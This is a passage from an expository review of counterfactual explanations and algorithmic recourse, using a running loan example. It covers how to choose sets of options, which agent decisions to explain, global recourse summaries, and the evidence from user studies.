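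With those three criteria, each scaled from 0 to 1, the candidate nearest the ideal point in Euclidean distance combines a raise of 10 thousand with a two-year wait. This compromise would suit neither an applicant who can only get a raise nor one who can only wait. Laugel and colleagues warn that combining criteria can satisfy each a little but none fully. They suggest showing options that make different trade-offs and letting the user choose, provided that the user can see the differences. An applicant can see which option changes fewer features, but not which lies in a denser region of the data.

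Researchers use a related idea to choose counterfactuals for experiments. For the study in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), they grouped counterfactuals by their scores on seven measures and drew 85 from the groups so that raters would see the full range.

### The cheapest option for an unknown user

The most direct approach is to consider who might receive the set. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions*, start from the observation that a person needs only one good option and will ignore the rest. They choose the set that minimises the expected minimum cost:

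EMC(S) = (1/M) Σᵢ min over s in S of costᵢ(x, s)

The program imagines M possible users, finds the cheapest option in the set for each of them, and averages those costs.

Suppose the lender's applicant is equally likely to be one of three people. A can get a raise fairly easily but hates the job, so the costs are 1 per income step and 3 per year of waiting. B likes the job but has little hope of a raise, so the costs are 3 per income step and 1 per year. A and B did pay late and can't change that. C paid on time and can have the record corrected at a cost of 1, but finds raises and waiting equally hard, at 3 per income step or year. The table shows each person's lowest cost as the lender adds options.

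| Options shown | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 thousand more | 4 | 12 | 12 | 9.33 |
| …and 4 more years | 4 | 4 | 12 | 6.67 |
| …and 10 thousand more with no late payment | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| …and any of the other five | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

No set of the same size has a lower average. With three options, everyone has their easiest route, so a fourth would not lower the average further. The three nearest counterfactuals would leave A and B with no route.

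The savings shrink from 2.67 to 1.67 to nothing. Returns diminish in this way for any list of users and costs. A new option helps a user only by the amount its cost falls below the lowest cost among the options they already have, and that lowest cost never rises as the set grows. Mathematicians call a measure of benefit with diminishing returns submodular.

Diminishing returns matter because finding the best set can be very slow. In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) study a related problem in which people change their features in response to the explanations they receive. They prove that choosing the best set of explanations is NP-hard. They also prove that the benefit is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns, and that it never falls as the set grows. Under these conditions, a greedy method, which repeatedly adds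 the explanation that helps most, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible benefit.

The greedy method can still miss the best set. In the lender example, each of the five options that keep the late payment has an average cost of 9.33, so any of them could come first. If the program starts with 10 thousand more and two more years, the cost is 8 for A and B and 12 for C. The best addition is then an option for C, which lowers the average to 7.67. A third option can help either A or B but not both, so the average ends at 6.33 instead of the best set's 5.

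To apply the guarantee, the lender has to put a finite cost on having no usable option. If that cost is 20, the best three options have a benefit of 20 − 5 = 15, and the greedy set above has 13.67, or 91% of it. The guaranteed minimum is only 63%, which would allow an average cost of 10.5. A single option has a lower average cost than that, so the guarantee is reassuring mainly for large problems that nobody can check by hand.

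The guarantee doesn't apply to DiCE's determinant, which never increases when a counterfactual is added to the set. The pair "20 thousand more" and "four more years" has a determinant of 0.99, higher than any set of three. The determinant can be used to compare sets of the same size, but unlike expected cost, it can't be used to decide whether another option is worth adding.

COLS, a program by Yadav and colleagues, starts with a complete set instead of using the greedy method. It makes small changes to the set's members and swaps in a changed option whenever this lowers the expected minimum cost. The set never gets worse, but the search may stop before finding the best possible one.

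### Guessing what changes cost

The lender example assumes that the lender knows the three possible applicants and their costs, but in practice the provider has to guess. Yadav and colleagues generate imaginary users by picking a random set of features that each user is willing to change, and a random preference among them. The user can't change any other feature. The cost of a change depends on how many steps it takes, how many percentiles it moves the person, or a mixture of the two. For example, going from a high-school education to a master's degree takes two steps, with a bachelor's degree in between.

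They tested the method on census data and on data about criminal defendants, with ten options per person and 1,000 simulated users to guide each search. Another simulated user, whose costs were not used in the search, then judged the options. This user counted as satisfied if at least one option cost less than 1, the maximum cost of changing a single feature. On the census data, COLS satisfied 73% of users, Ustun and colleagues' method 50% and DiCE 2%.

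DiCE's result is so low partly because it changed 53% of the features on average, compared with 24% for COLS, and an option fails if it includes even one change the user refuses. In Stępka and colleagues' tests on census data, DiCE changed fewer than two features out of 11, so its settings may explain much of the difference.

In another experiment, the researchers ran the same basic search with four different objectives. Maximising diversity satisfied none of the simulated users, proximity and sparsity each satisfied about 10%, and expected minimum cost satisfied 50%. This is good evidence that spreading options across the feature space is a poor substitute for considering what people can do. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for real applicants, because the simulated users came from the same distribution as the imaginary ones that guided the search. Performance hardly fell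 when the search assumed that users counted steps but they counted percentiles, or the reverse, though in both cases the researchers had written the rules for what users care about.

The study's human evaluation also did not test whether the simulated users' preferences were realistic. Three computer science students read the profiles and preferences of 100 simulated users and judged which options each user would prefer. They chose the options from COLS in 57% of cases and those from Ustun and colleagues' method in 25%. Because the researchers supplied the preferences, these results show only that the options matched them.

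Yadav and colleagues found that small sets provided most of the benefit and that as few as three options worked well, which agrees with the lender example. A provider with a reasonable idea of what people can do therefore doesn't need to show a long list.

More recent work treats the costs as the main problem. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) criticises the usual practice of fixing the cost function before anyone uses the system and never updating it based on users' reactions. For instance, the program keeps recommending courses even if most applicants ignore that advice. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) tested a method that uses individual costs and found that it recommended changing a person's least preferred features much less often than when all features had the same cost.

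*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* also warns against confusing what is difficult with what is impossible. Suppose the lender assumes that A and B could remove the late payment at a cost of 5, when they can't remove it. The best single option then appears to be one that removes it, with an average cost of 8.33 instead of 9.33. The lender would show everyone an option that only C can use and count this as an improvement. Users can also make the opposite mistake and rule out changes that are merely difficult, which may leave the program with nothing good to offer. Asking applicants about their limits would help only if they understood how the program would use their answers.

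## Choosing which of a system's many decisions to explain

When explaining a refused loan, the provider mainly has to pick a few counterfactuals. A policy can make thousands of decisions in an hour, so somebody first has to choose which moment to explain. They also have to choose which action to contrast with the one the policy took.

The bike-sharing agent studied by Gajcin and colleagues shows how these choices multiply. With five stations and up to ten bikes per move, the agent has 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 possible transfers, so in any state there are 199 it did not choose. The researchers recorded 306 states, which gives 306 × 199 = 60,894 possible questions of the form "why this transfer and not that one?" Three counterfactuals per question would make 182,682 explanations. At 191 seconds per search, RACCER's tree search would take about 135 days to answer every question once.

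### High stakes and close calls

One approach is to show the moments when a wrong action would cost the agent most. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A decision's importance is the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions. When the taxi chooses between the main road, with a Q-value of 8.1, and the side street, with 7.45, the importance is only 0.65. If a pedestrian steps into the road, and braking has a Q-value of 8 while driving on has −50, the importance is 58.

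The HIGHLIGHTS program monitors the agent in 50 simulations and keeps the five most important moments. It replaces the least important moment in the summary whenever it finds a more important one. It shows each moment as a clip of 40 consecutive states, so viewers can see what led up to the decision and what followed.

All five clips may show much the same thing, so Amir and Amir also made a version that compares each new moment with the most similar one in the summary. Suppose the taxi's summary contains two pedestrian encounters, with importances of 58 and 55, and a low-fuel moment with an importance of 20. If the program finds another pedestrian encounter with an importance of 57, the basic version drops the low-fuel moment. The diversity version can only replace one of the pedestrian encounters, so the low-fuel moment stays. But the rule is less effective at adding variety. If the summary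 is already full of pedestrian encounters like these, a low-fuel moment with an importance of 20 can't replace any of them.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three agents trained on 200, 400 and 2,000 games of Pacman. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time and chose which one should play for them, with a small bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips misled people most when the agents differed most in skill, possibly because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment with 48 people, the diversity version did better than the basic one on the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents.

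People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In one comparison, they did better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see only a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

They also acknowledge weaknesses in their measure of importance. It relies on the agent's own Q-values, so a dangerous moment may get a low score if the agent is badly trained. It also works poorly when there are many possible actions, because the worst one may be something the agent would never do. A taxi on a bridge could always swerve into the river, which would make every moment on the bridge look important.

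Another approach is to select the decisions about which the policy is most uncertain, often measured by the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero when the policy is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. With probabilities of 66% and 34% for the two roads, the taxi's entropy is 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two actions. When the pedestrian steps out, the taxi is almost certain to brake, so the entropy is close to zero. This approach would therefore select the choice of road, while HIGHLIGHTS would select the decision to brake for the pedestrian. Uncertain decisions probably suit counterfactual explanations better, since a small change could lead to a different action. But someone judging whether the taxi is safe needs to see how it responds to the pedestrian.

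### How selection shapes an experiment

In their test with a faulty Space Invaders agent, Olson and colleagues used entropy to select ten frames for each agent, at least ten steps apart, from a single game. They don't specify in their description of the rule whether they wanted high or low entropy. The earlier work they cite for this score looked for moments when one action was clearly better than the others, which would mean low entropy.

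For the group that saw generated screens, the researchers chose the contrast action that required the largest change in latent space, excluding the action of doing nothing. For the group that saw real frames, they used whichever other action had the nearest frame. They chose each rule to get the best pictures from its method, because the smallest change often left a generated screen looking the same, while the largest would have retrieved real frames that looked nothing like the original. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the selection rule.

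Gajcin and Dusparic used the diversity version of HIGHLIGHTS to pick states for their study of RACCER, but in most of the states it returned, the agent should shoot the dragon. This is probably because shooting the dragon earns ten points and every other action carries a penalty. They altered the program to include a wider range of Q-values, selected 20 states, and randomly assigned ten for people to study and ten for the test. The RACCER group's 76% accuracy therefore applies to states that the same rule had picked as informative, and people might do better or worse on ordinary ones.

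Gajcin and Dusparic showed only two counterfactuals per state, one for chopping and one for shooting, to limit participants' mental effort. These were the most interesting actions in the game, but the counterfactuals didn't explain why the agent went left rather than right. The researchers also removed unrealistic states. If this excluded the impossible states that GANterfactual-RL sometimes generates, the comparison made that method look better than it would in everyday use.

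For the bike-sharing test, Gajcin and colleagues explained the 100 states with the largest gap between the best and worst actions. The task has some 200 possible transfers, and Amir and Amir expected the gap to work badly on problems of this kind. The 99% success rate covers only these 100 states, a third of those recorded. Testing every explanation method with the same contrast actions, and including some randomly chosen states, would show how much of a result comes from the selection.

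### One change for many people

A provider can summarise many decisions instead of selecting a few to explain. A global counterfactual explanation gives one change, or a short list of changes, that would reverse the decision for a whole group. These summaries are mainly for developers and auditors who want to know how a model treats different people.

Suppose the lender has refused five applicants, who are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 60 points short. Raising everyone's income by 20 thousand, or four steps, would get four of them approved. Getting the fifth approved would mean raising everyone's income by 60 thousand, or twelve steps. Choosing a single change for everyone therefore involves a trade-off between how many applicants it gets approved and how large it is.

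Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, reduce this conflict by fixing only the direction of the change. Each person's counterfactual is

x' = x + kδ

where δ is the shared direction and k is the smallest multiple of it that works for that person. If the shared direction is "more income", the five applicants need 1, 2, 3, 4 and 12 steps. Everyone is covered, at an average cost of 4.4 steps instead of 12.

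A summary can also give different groups different changes. In AReS, the method that Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, propose, each rule describes a group, a condition and a change. One rule for the lender might be: "Among applicants with one late payment, if income is 40 thousand, raise it to 60 thousand." Leaving out constants that don't affect the choice, the program looks for the set of rules that maximises

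λ₁ × people matched − λ₂ × failures − λ₃ × difficulty of the features − λ₄ × size of the changes

The λs are weights, and a failure is a person who matches a rule but whom the model would still refuse after the change. In their experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju allowed at most 20 rules, seven conditions per rule and ten groups. The share of people for whom the changes worked stopped rising at about 10 to 15 rules.

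A simpler way to build such a list is to keep adding the change that helps the most new people per unit of cost. *Generating Intervention Hypotheses using Explainable Explanations on Graphs* (2026) does this for high-risk cases in a network, with a limit on total cost. Suppose the limit is 10, one change helps 12 people at a cost of 2, and another helps 50 at a cost of 10. The program picks the first because it helps six people per unit of cost instead of five, but that leaves only 8 units, too few for the second. The program therefore finishes by checking whether any single change would help more people than the whole list.

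A weighted sum also requires someone to decide in advance how many failures are worth a given saving in cost. SOGAR, the method in *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026), instead computes the whole Pareto front between cost and failures. It sorts refused people into groups with a small decision tree and gives each group one change to make. The table shows the paper's results for one model on German credit data, where cost is how many percentiles a person has to move in the feature that shifts most. CET also uses a tree, and GLANCE groups similar people and merges the groups.

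| Method | Average cost | Change fails for |
|---|---|---|
| AReS | 19 percentiles | 65% |
| CET | 13 percentiles | 31% |
| GLOBE-CE | 91 percentiles | 23% |
| GLANCE | 52 percentiles | under 1% |
| SOGAR | 11 percentiles | 3% |

SOGAR does better partly because it minimises exactly these two measures and the table shows the summary with the lowest sum of the two. It didn't always have the lowest failure rate. In one test on census data, its changes required a shift of 30 percentiles and failed to reverse the decision for 34% of people, while GLANCE's required a shift of 96 percentiles and failed for under 1%. Few people could make GLANCE's changes, because a shift of 96 percentiles takes someone from near the bottom of the population to near the top.

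### People and failures that a summary leaves out

The example rule for the lender works for applicants who have been in their job for at least two years. It also matches people who have just started a job, but the lender would still refuse them after the raise, and the wording of the rule doesn't show this. Rawal and Lakkaraju recommend printing each rule's success rate beside it and warn that errors may hide a model's bias against groups with few members in the data.

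Averages can also hide the people for whom a decision is hardest to reverse. In an example from Ley and colleagues on German credit data, changing only the status of a bank account would have reversed the decision for 81.2% of refused applicants, with a difficulty score of 1 for each. Adding changes to two other features raised coverage to 93.9% and the average score to only 1.12, but the newly covered applicants had scores of 1.8 or more. The remaining 6.1% still had no change that worked.

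Leaving out how many people each rule applies to can reverse the impression a summary gives. Ley and colleagues built a model whose hardest rule for women required three changes and whose hardest rule for men required two. But 90% of the refused women needed only one change, while 90% of the refused men needed two, so men needed more changes on average. None of the eight people who saw AReS's rules described this correctly, compared with seven of the eight who saw GLOBE-CE's summary, which included the numbers of people. The groups were small, but the missing numbers are a convincing explanation for the difference. AReS had done well in Rawal and Lakkaraju's own study, where the model required one racial group to change twice as many features and 90% of those who saw AReS's rules noticed a bias, compared with 20% of those who saw averages of individual explanations.

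Even a summary with accurate numbers may give a misleading picture of inequality. On census data, Chatzis and colleagues found 4,142 summaries on the Pareto front, and women fared worse than men in 96.4% of them when the size of the required changes and the failures were considered together. The gap was narrowest among summaries that rarely failed but required large changes, the kind that GLOBE-CE and GLANCE produce, so an auditor with only one of those summaries would have underestimated it.

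A set of changes can have high coverage even when no single change works for everyone it covers. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) distinguishes the share of people who can use at least one change in a set from the largest share who can all use the same one. If one change works for 60 people out of 100, another works for 50, and 30 people can use either, the set helps 80 people but no single change helps more than 60. A change that works for a whole group may still suit some members badly. Furman and colleagues found that changes designed for the centre of a group pushed members at its edges towards combinations of features that are rare in real data.

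Small groups may never get a rule of their own. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's experiments, AReS considered only conditions that applied to at least 1% of cases. In the census audit, SOGAR formed no group of fewer than 500 people. *GALACTIC* (2026), which summarises how to move time series from one cluster to another, penalises each case left unexplained and each change added to the summary. Adding a change that would help only a few unusual cases may therefore increase the total penalty.

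Summaries of a policy can miss rare failures because those failures may never occur in the simulations from which the examples are chosen. If a taxi makes a dangerous mistake on one journey in a thousand, 50 simulated journeys have only about a 5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of including one. Engineers have to look for such failures deliberately, for example by starting simulations in dangerous situations.

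It is much easier to find the people a group's change would not help, because the provider only has to apply the change to each person's record and rerun the model. The provider can then search for an individual counterfactual for everyone the model would still reject.

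## What users ask for and what helps them

A counterfactual tailored to one person can still be the wrong one to show, because people want explanations for different reasons. A refused applicant wants to get a loan, a broker who sends the lender hundreds of applications wants to predict its decisions, and an auditor wants to know whether its model has faults.

### Three aims

The broker can work out the lender's whole rule from three counterfactuals, as long as the broker knows that the rule adds up points and that each change is minimal. The three are 20 thousand more in income, four more years in the job, and 10 thousand more in income with no late payment. The first two show that a year in the job counts as much as 5 thousand in income. Comparing the first with the third shows that a late payment cancels out 10 thousand of income. The third is no use to an applicant who did pay late, but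 without it the broker wouldn't learn how much a late payment matters.

Repetition also helps people predict a system. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) found in a user study that people learned more about how a system worked when the counterfactuals for many similar cases all changed the same features. Explaining every refusal in terms of income would therefore suit the broker, but not an applicant who can't get a raise but could easily wait.

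Someone looking for faults in a model needs to see changes that nobody could make. *DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020) presents an interactive program for exploring counterfactuals and illustrates it with imagined users, one of whom is a developer checking a credit-risk model. For a man the model rates as a good risk, every counterfactual that makes him a bad risk either gives him a lower-ranked job or changes his sex to female. When the developer rules out job changes, only the change of sex is left, which is a strong sign that the model may discriminate. A search limited to actionable changes would have missed this.

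| Aim | Useful counterfactuals | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the system | Show how much each feature counts, across many cases | Accuracy on new cases |
| Get a better decision | Ask for changes this person can make | Whether the person gets it |
| Find faults | Change features that shouldn't matter | Whether people find a known fault |

Few experiments use the test that matches the aim. Many instead ask people how satisfied they are, a measure that does not appear in the table's last column.

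### The outcome the user expected

The simplest way to narrow down the counterfactuals is to ask the person which outcome they expected. Otherwise, a system with many possible actions has to guess which alternative to compare its decision with. Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Finding Uncommon Ground* that a household robot could instead work out which part of its reasoning the user doesn't already know.

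In one example, a robot helps to bake a birthday cake that has to stay cool until the evening. The cake is too big for the fridge, but it is cool outside, so the robot puts it on the patio. The owner asks why. "Because it has to stay cool" is true, but the owner already knows that. An owner who doesn't know the cake is too big needs to hear that a smaller one would have gone in the fridge. An owner who knows the cake is too big but thinks it is warm outside needs to hear about the temperature.

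The robot keeps a record of how likely the owner is to know or accept each fact and rule it relies on. It ranks facts the owner told it highest, then facts the owner has probably noticed, then facts the owner merely hasn't disputed. When the owner asks for an explanation, the robot picks the fact or rule in its reasoning that the owner is least likely to know or accept. If the owner has been in the kitchen all day and has never mentioned the weather, the robot picks the temperature outside.

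Spillner and colleagues did not test the idea on people, and they acknowledge that several items may have no support or that the owner may have changed their mind. The method also depends on a long history with one user, which a lender doesn't have with a new applicant. It would give different people different explanations of the same decision, and Spillner and colleagues accept that this may be unsuitable in medicine or law.

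### Setting limits and exploring

People can also rule out changes themselves. In another of Cheng and colleagues' imagined cases, a model predicts that a master's programme will reject a student. He asks for 15 counterfactuals that keep his university's rating the same. More than half require exam scores he doesn't think he can reach. He then fixes his grade average as well, caps two exam scores and searches again. He settles on slightly higher scores and a stronger letter of recommendation. There is little real evidence for the software, because Cheng and colleagues interviewed only three medical students, who had each tried it for 20 minutes. Two had doubts about patients using it alone, but said they would like to use it with patients.

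Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023), in *GAM Coach*, tested a similar tool on more people. It works with generalised additive models, which add up points for each feature like the lender's rule, but the points can follow a curve. The tool starts with five plans for getting a loan. Users can then rate how hard each feature is to change, from "very easy" to "impossible", set an acceptable range for it, and limit how many features a plan may change. An integer-programming solver produces new plans that fit these settings. Users can also try what-if queries.

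The researchers recruited 50 crowd-workers and analysed the results of the 41 who passed a quiz about the tool. Each pretended to be a refused applicant and searched until they found at least one satisfactory plan. Thirty-three chose plans that reflected their own settings, and eight chose from the initial plans. Participants typically went through three rounds, or about 15 plans, and took just under nine minutes on average. Their settings differed widely. Six of the chosen plans came from settings that made the loan amount very easy to change, and nine came from settings that made it impossible to change.

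That disagreement is good evidence against using the same costs for everyone. The 33 to 8 split is weaker evidence that the settings led to better plans, because people who used the settings also saw more plans, and the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to a version without the settings.

People who were looking for advice also tried to understand the model. Although what-if queries had no effect on the plans, 32 of the 41 people used them, and about 60% of the features they tried were not in the plan on the screen. Seven people reported plans that made no sense to them. One person saw a plan to borrow $13 more and another to borrow $1,613 less. The plan to borrow $13 more is absurd as advice, but it could help the model's developers work out where to look for a fault.

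### Learning preferences from choices

Most people would struggle to say how many times harder a raise is than another year in the same job. They can more easily say which of two plans they prefer. In *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues present PEAR, a program that estimates a person's costs from such choices. It assumes that changing feature k from sₖ to s'ₖ costs

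wₖ |s'ₖ − sₖ| + Σ wⱼₖ sⱼ

where wₖ is how hard this person finds each unit of change. The sum runs over other features j that make the change easier or harder. For instance, a manager may find it easier to get a raise than a junior employee does. The program doesn't know the weights, so it starts with a probability distribution over them and then repeats five steps:

1. It searches for plans that the model would approve and that look cheap under its current estimate of the weights.
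2. It selects two to four of these plans to show.
3. The person picks the one they prefer.
4. It gives more probability to weights that would make this choice likely, and less to the others.
5. It imagines that the person has carried out the first action in the chosen plan, and prepares the next question from there. If that action is enough for approval, it goes back to the person's actual situation.

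In the experiments, the program asked up to ten questions and then computed a final plan from the average of the remaining weights.

Suppose the lender thinks an applicant is equally likely to be A or B from the earlier example. The late payment has to stay for both. An income step costs A 1 and a year costs A 3, while for B the costs are the other way round. The lender could ask the applicant to choose between 20 thousand more in income and four more years in the job. The lower-cost option would cost 4 for either applicant, so the average is 4. If the second option were instead 15 thousand more and one more year, A's lower-cost option would still cost 4, but B's would cost 10, for an average of 7. PEAR looks for the options with the lowest average, so it would ask the first question. This average is the expected minimum cost in Yadav and colleagues' method, so options that make a good question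 are also a good set to offer.

If the applicant chooses the raise, they are probably A, but people sometimes choose carelessly. PEAR's more realistic version allows for this by making the probability of choosing a plan proportional to exp(−λ × cost), where a smaller λ means more erratic choices. With λ = 0.25, A would choose the raise 88% of the time and B 12% of the time. If the applicant chooses the raise, that one answer therefore increases the probability that they are A from 50% to 88%, and the expected cost of recommending the raise falls from 8 to about 5.

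De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on simulated people from census and credit data. They measured how much avoidable effort was left in its plans, from 0% for a plan as good as one based on how hard each change actually is for that person, to 100% for a plan no better than one for the average person. After ten questions with four options each and no careless answers, 9% was left on the census data and 15% on the credit data. With two options per question and some careless answers, 40% and 45% were left.

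The paper describes these plans as costing at least 50% less than plans that ignore preferences, but that figure covers only the avoidable part of the cost. When answers were sometimes careless, the total cost of PEAR's plans was 49% lower on the census data and 38% lower on the credit data than with the method it extends. Another method, CSCF, produced plans with nearly as low a cost without asking any questions, but it found a plan for only 78% of people on the census data and 57% on the credit data, compared with 100% and 89% for PEAR. Its average cost is probably low partly because it failed on the difficult cases.

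Simulated users don't get tired, but a real person would have to look at up to 40 plans to answer ten questions with four options each, compared with about 15 in the GAM Coach experiment. The researchers also drew the simulated preferences from the kind of distribution that PEAR assumes. They note that PEAR still needs to be tested on real users.

Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, tested two interfaces with 12 students. Each student played two refused applicants, one using a guided interface that learned from their answers and the other using an exploratory interface modelled on GAM Coach. The guided interface showed one plan at a time and asked how good it was and how achievable each change would be. Ratings of the two interfaces did not differ significantly, but with 12 people only a very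 large difference would have been detectable. Several students found it more exciting to have more plans and more control, while one said that exploring took too much time and was confusing. The paper also reports correlations between the ratings and the time people spent, but one is printed as 2.6, which is impossible because a correlation can't be greater than 1.

### Standard metrics and people's ratings

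A provider that doesn't consult users has to rely on metrics such as proximity and sparsity. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues compared seven such metrics with the opinions of 167 people. The 85 counterfactuals in the study concerned whether mushrooms are poisonous, how obese people are and whether patients have heart disease. Each person rated 12 counterfactuals, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. The questions included whether the explanation was understandable, plausible and satisfying, and the researchers averaged the answers into one quality score.

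Six of the seven metrics had almost no correlation with this score (between -0.1 and 0.1). The exception was the trust score, which divides a counterfactual's distance from the nearest cases in any other class by its distance from the nearest cases in its new class. For example, a counterfactual with distances of 4 and 2 units has a trust score of 4 / 2 = 2. The trust score's correlation with quality was 0.31, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation.

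The pattern also changed from one dataset to the next. For mushrooms, ratings correlated negatively (as low as −0.64) with several metrics, including the number of features changed and the total size of the change. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease none was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. But on the scale they describe, 1 means "definitely yes" and 4 means "definitely no", so a low number is a good rating. Unless they reversed the scale before calculating the correlations, the signs imply the opposite preferences, though the correlations are equally strong.

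Combining metrics didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and on average each kind they could evaluate predicted the ratings worse than guessing the mean. This is partly because each dataset had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals, too few to fit the models well. Within one dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. The study is therefore good evidence that no standard metric can replace people's opinions, but it doesn't show that the metrics are irrelevant to them. All the counterfactuals also came from a single method that already searches for close and typical cases, so they may have varied too little for some metrics to matter.

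The study doesn't show how well the metrics identify good advice. Nobody can act on a counterfactual about the smell of a mushroom, and none of the five questions asked whether a change was achievable.

### Ranges instead of single values

Most counterfactuals give a single new value for each changed feature, such as an income of 60 thousand. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, and every combination within those ranges must lead to the contrast outcome. For example, the lender's applicant would be approved with any income from 60 to 65 thousand and any time in the job from two to three years, with the late payment unchanged.

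In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested such ranges in an online experiment. They asked 236 crowd-workers to estimate house prices with a model's help and randomly assigned them to see no explanation, feature attributions, single-value counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described what would lower the model's predicted price by €50,000.

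The experiment had three parts:

- **Estimating with help.** In 20 rounds, people saw a house, the model's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price. Compared with the group without explanations, errors were 0.16 standard deviations smaller with interval counterfactuals (p < 0.05), 0.12 smaller with single values (p = 0.079) and 0.10 smaller with attributions (p = 0.163).
- **Predicting the model.** In another 20 rounds, people saw only the house and estimated both its true price and the model's prediction. The groups did not differ significantly on either.
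- **Choosing whom to trust.** In 30 rounds, people either let the model estimate the price or did it themselves. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, but only when people could see all the features of the house.

Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, though they write that their results clearly show the superiority of interval counterfactuals. The gains of 0.16 and 0.12 are close together, though only one is statistically significant. The experiment supports using interval counterfactuals rather than no explanation, but it can't show that they are better than single values.

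People were probably right to choose the model more often in this experiment, because they tended to make larger errors on their own. But Röber and colleagues didn't vary the model's accuracy, so it is unclear whether people would also have trusted a bad model more.

### Feeling helped and being helped

In experiments reported in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) compared counterfactual and causal explanations of the same decisions. One system decided whether people had drunk too much to drive. The counterfactual explanation for one person, Elliot, was that he would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. The causal explanation was that he was under the limit because he had drunk on a full stomach. A second system decided whether chemicals were safe to handle, a subject few people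 have prior beliefs about.

In the first experiment, 177 people saw 16 decisions with explanations of one kind and rated how helpful each one was. They then predicted the system's decisions in 16 new cases without explanations and rated their confidence in each prediction. People found the counterfactual explanations more helpful than the causal ones, but the counterfactual explanations did not lead to more accurate predictions. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren, Keane and Byrne had measured trust and satisfaction instead of helpfulness. Celar and Byrne report that people in that study trusted a system more and were more satisfied with it if it gave counterfactual explanations, but that both kinds of explanation helped them equally with predictions.

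In Celar and Byrne's second experiment, people made their own decisions about the new cases instead of predicting the system's, and those who had seen counterfactual explanations were more accurate than those who had seen causal ones. Counterfactual explanations had given no such advantage when people predicted the system's decisions. Similarly, in the house-price experiment, interval counterfactuals improved people's own estimates when they could see the model's prediction but didn't help them predict the model's output.

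Celar and Byrne's account might explain why counterfactuals help at all. On this account, a causal explanation makes people think of what happened, whereas a counterfactual makes them think of both what happened and the alternative, which gives them more information but takes more mental effort. The account doesn't explain why the benefit should depend on whose decision people are judging.

*Explanations and Familiarity in XAI* (Celar, 2023), a thesis on four experiments with 731 people, reports that counterfactual explanations improved people's own decisions only when the system was correct. In the last two experiments, the systems' decisions and explanations were wrong. People found the incorrect explanations less helpful when they were about alcohol than when they were about chemicals, probably because they could tell that something was wrong. So a person who knows nothing about a subject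 may be unable to use even a clear counterfactual to find faults. None of the experiments had a group without explanations, so they show only how the two kinds of explanation compare.

Helpfulness ratings are poor evidence that people understand a system. In studies of policies and of the alien zoo, people felt more confident without doing better, or did better without rating the explanations more highly. Users' opinions deserve more weight when the explanation is meant as advice, because only the applicant knows whether they could get a raise. Even then, asking people to choose between specific plans is more informative than asking how satisfied they are overall.

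### How many to show

Few experiments have directly tested how many counterfactuals people should see, and research with users is scarce in general. Celar and Byrne cite a review of almost 120 papers on counterfactual explanations, fewer than 20% of which tested how people understood such explanations.

Laugel and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing people several explanations improved their understanding of a classifier and their satisfaction. Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, warn that seeing several at once may confuse people who know little about machine learning or the subject. They therefore designed an interface that helps people compare the counterfactuals, and report encouraging results on comprehension. The best number to show may therefore depend on the layout, since three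 counterfactuals side by side with the differences marked are easier to take in than three separate paragraphs.

Other evidence is indirect. In the GAM Coach experiment, people saw about 15 plans but kept 1.54 on average, and the plans they kept changed about two features each. In tests of PEAR, simulated users did better with four options per question than with two. In Yadav and colleagues' simulations, three options in total provided most of the benefit. Neither set of simulations accounted for the effort of reading the options.

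The right number of counterfactuals probably also depends on the aim. For an applicant, a longer list helps only if the provider can't guess which plan would work. The broker can learn something from each additional counterfactual until the rule is clear. A direct test would randomly assign people to see one, three or ten counterfactuals from the same program and measure success separately for each aim.

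### People with nothing at stake

Almost everyone in these experiments was a paid volunteer or a student, and the decisions had no effect on their lives. Röber and colleagues paid participants £1.50 for a task that took about 25 minutes, and those who performed well had a better chance of winning a £50 gift card. One student in the experiment by Esfahani and colleagues said the guided interface might be more interesting to someone who wanted a real loan.

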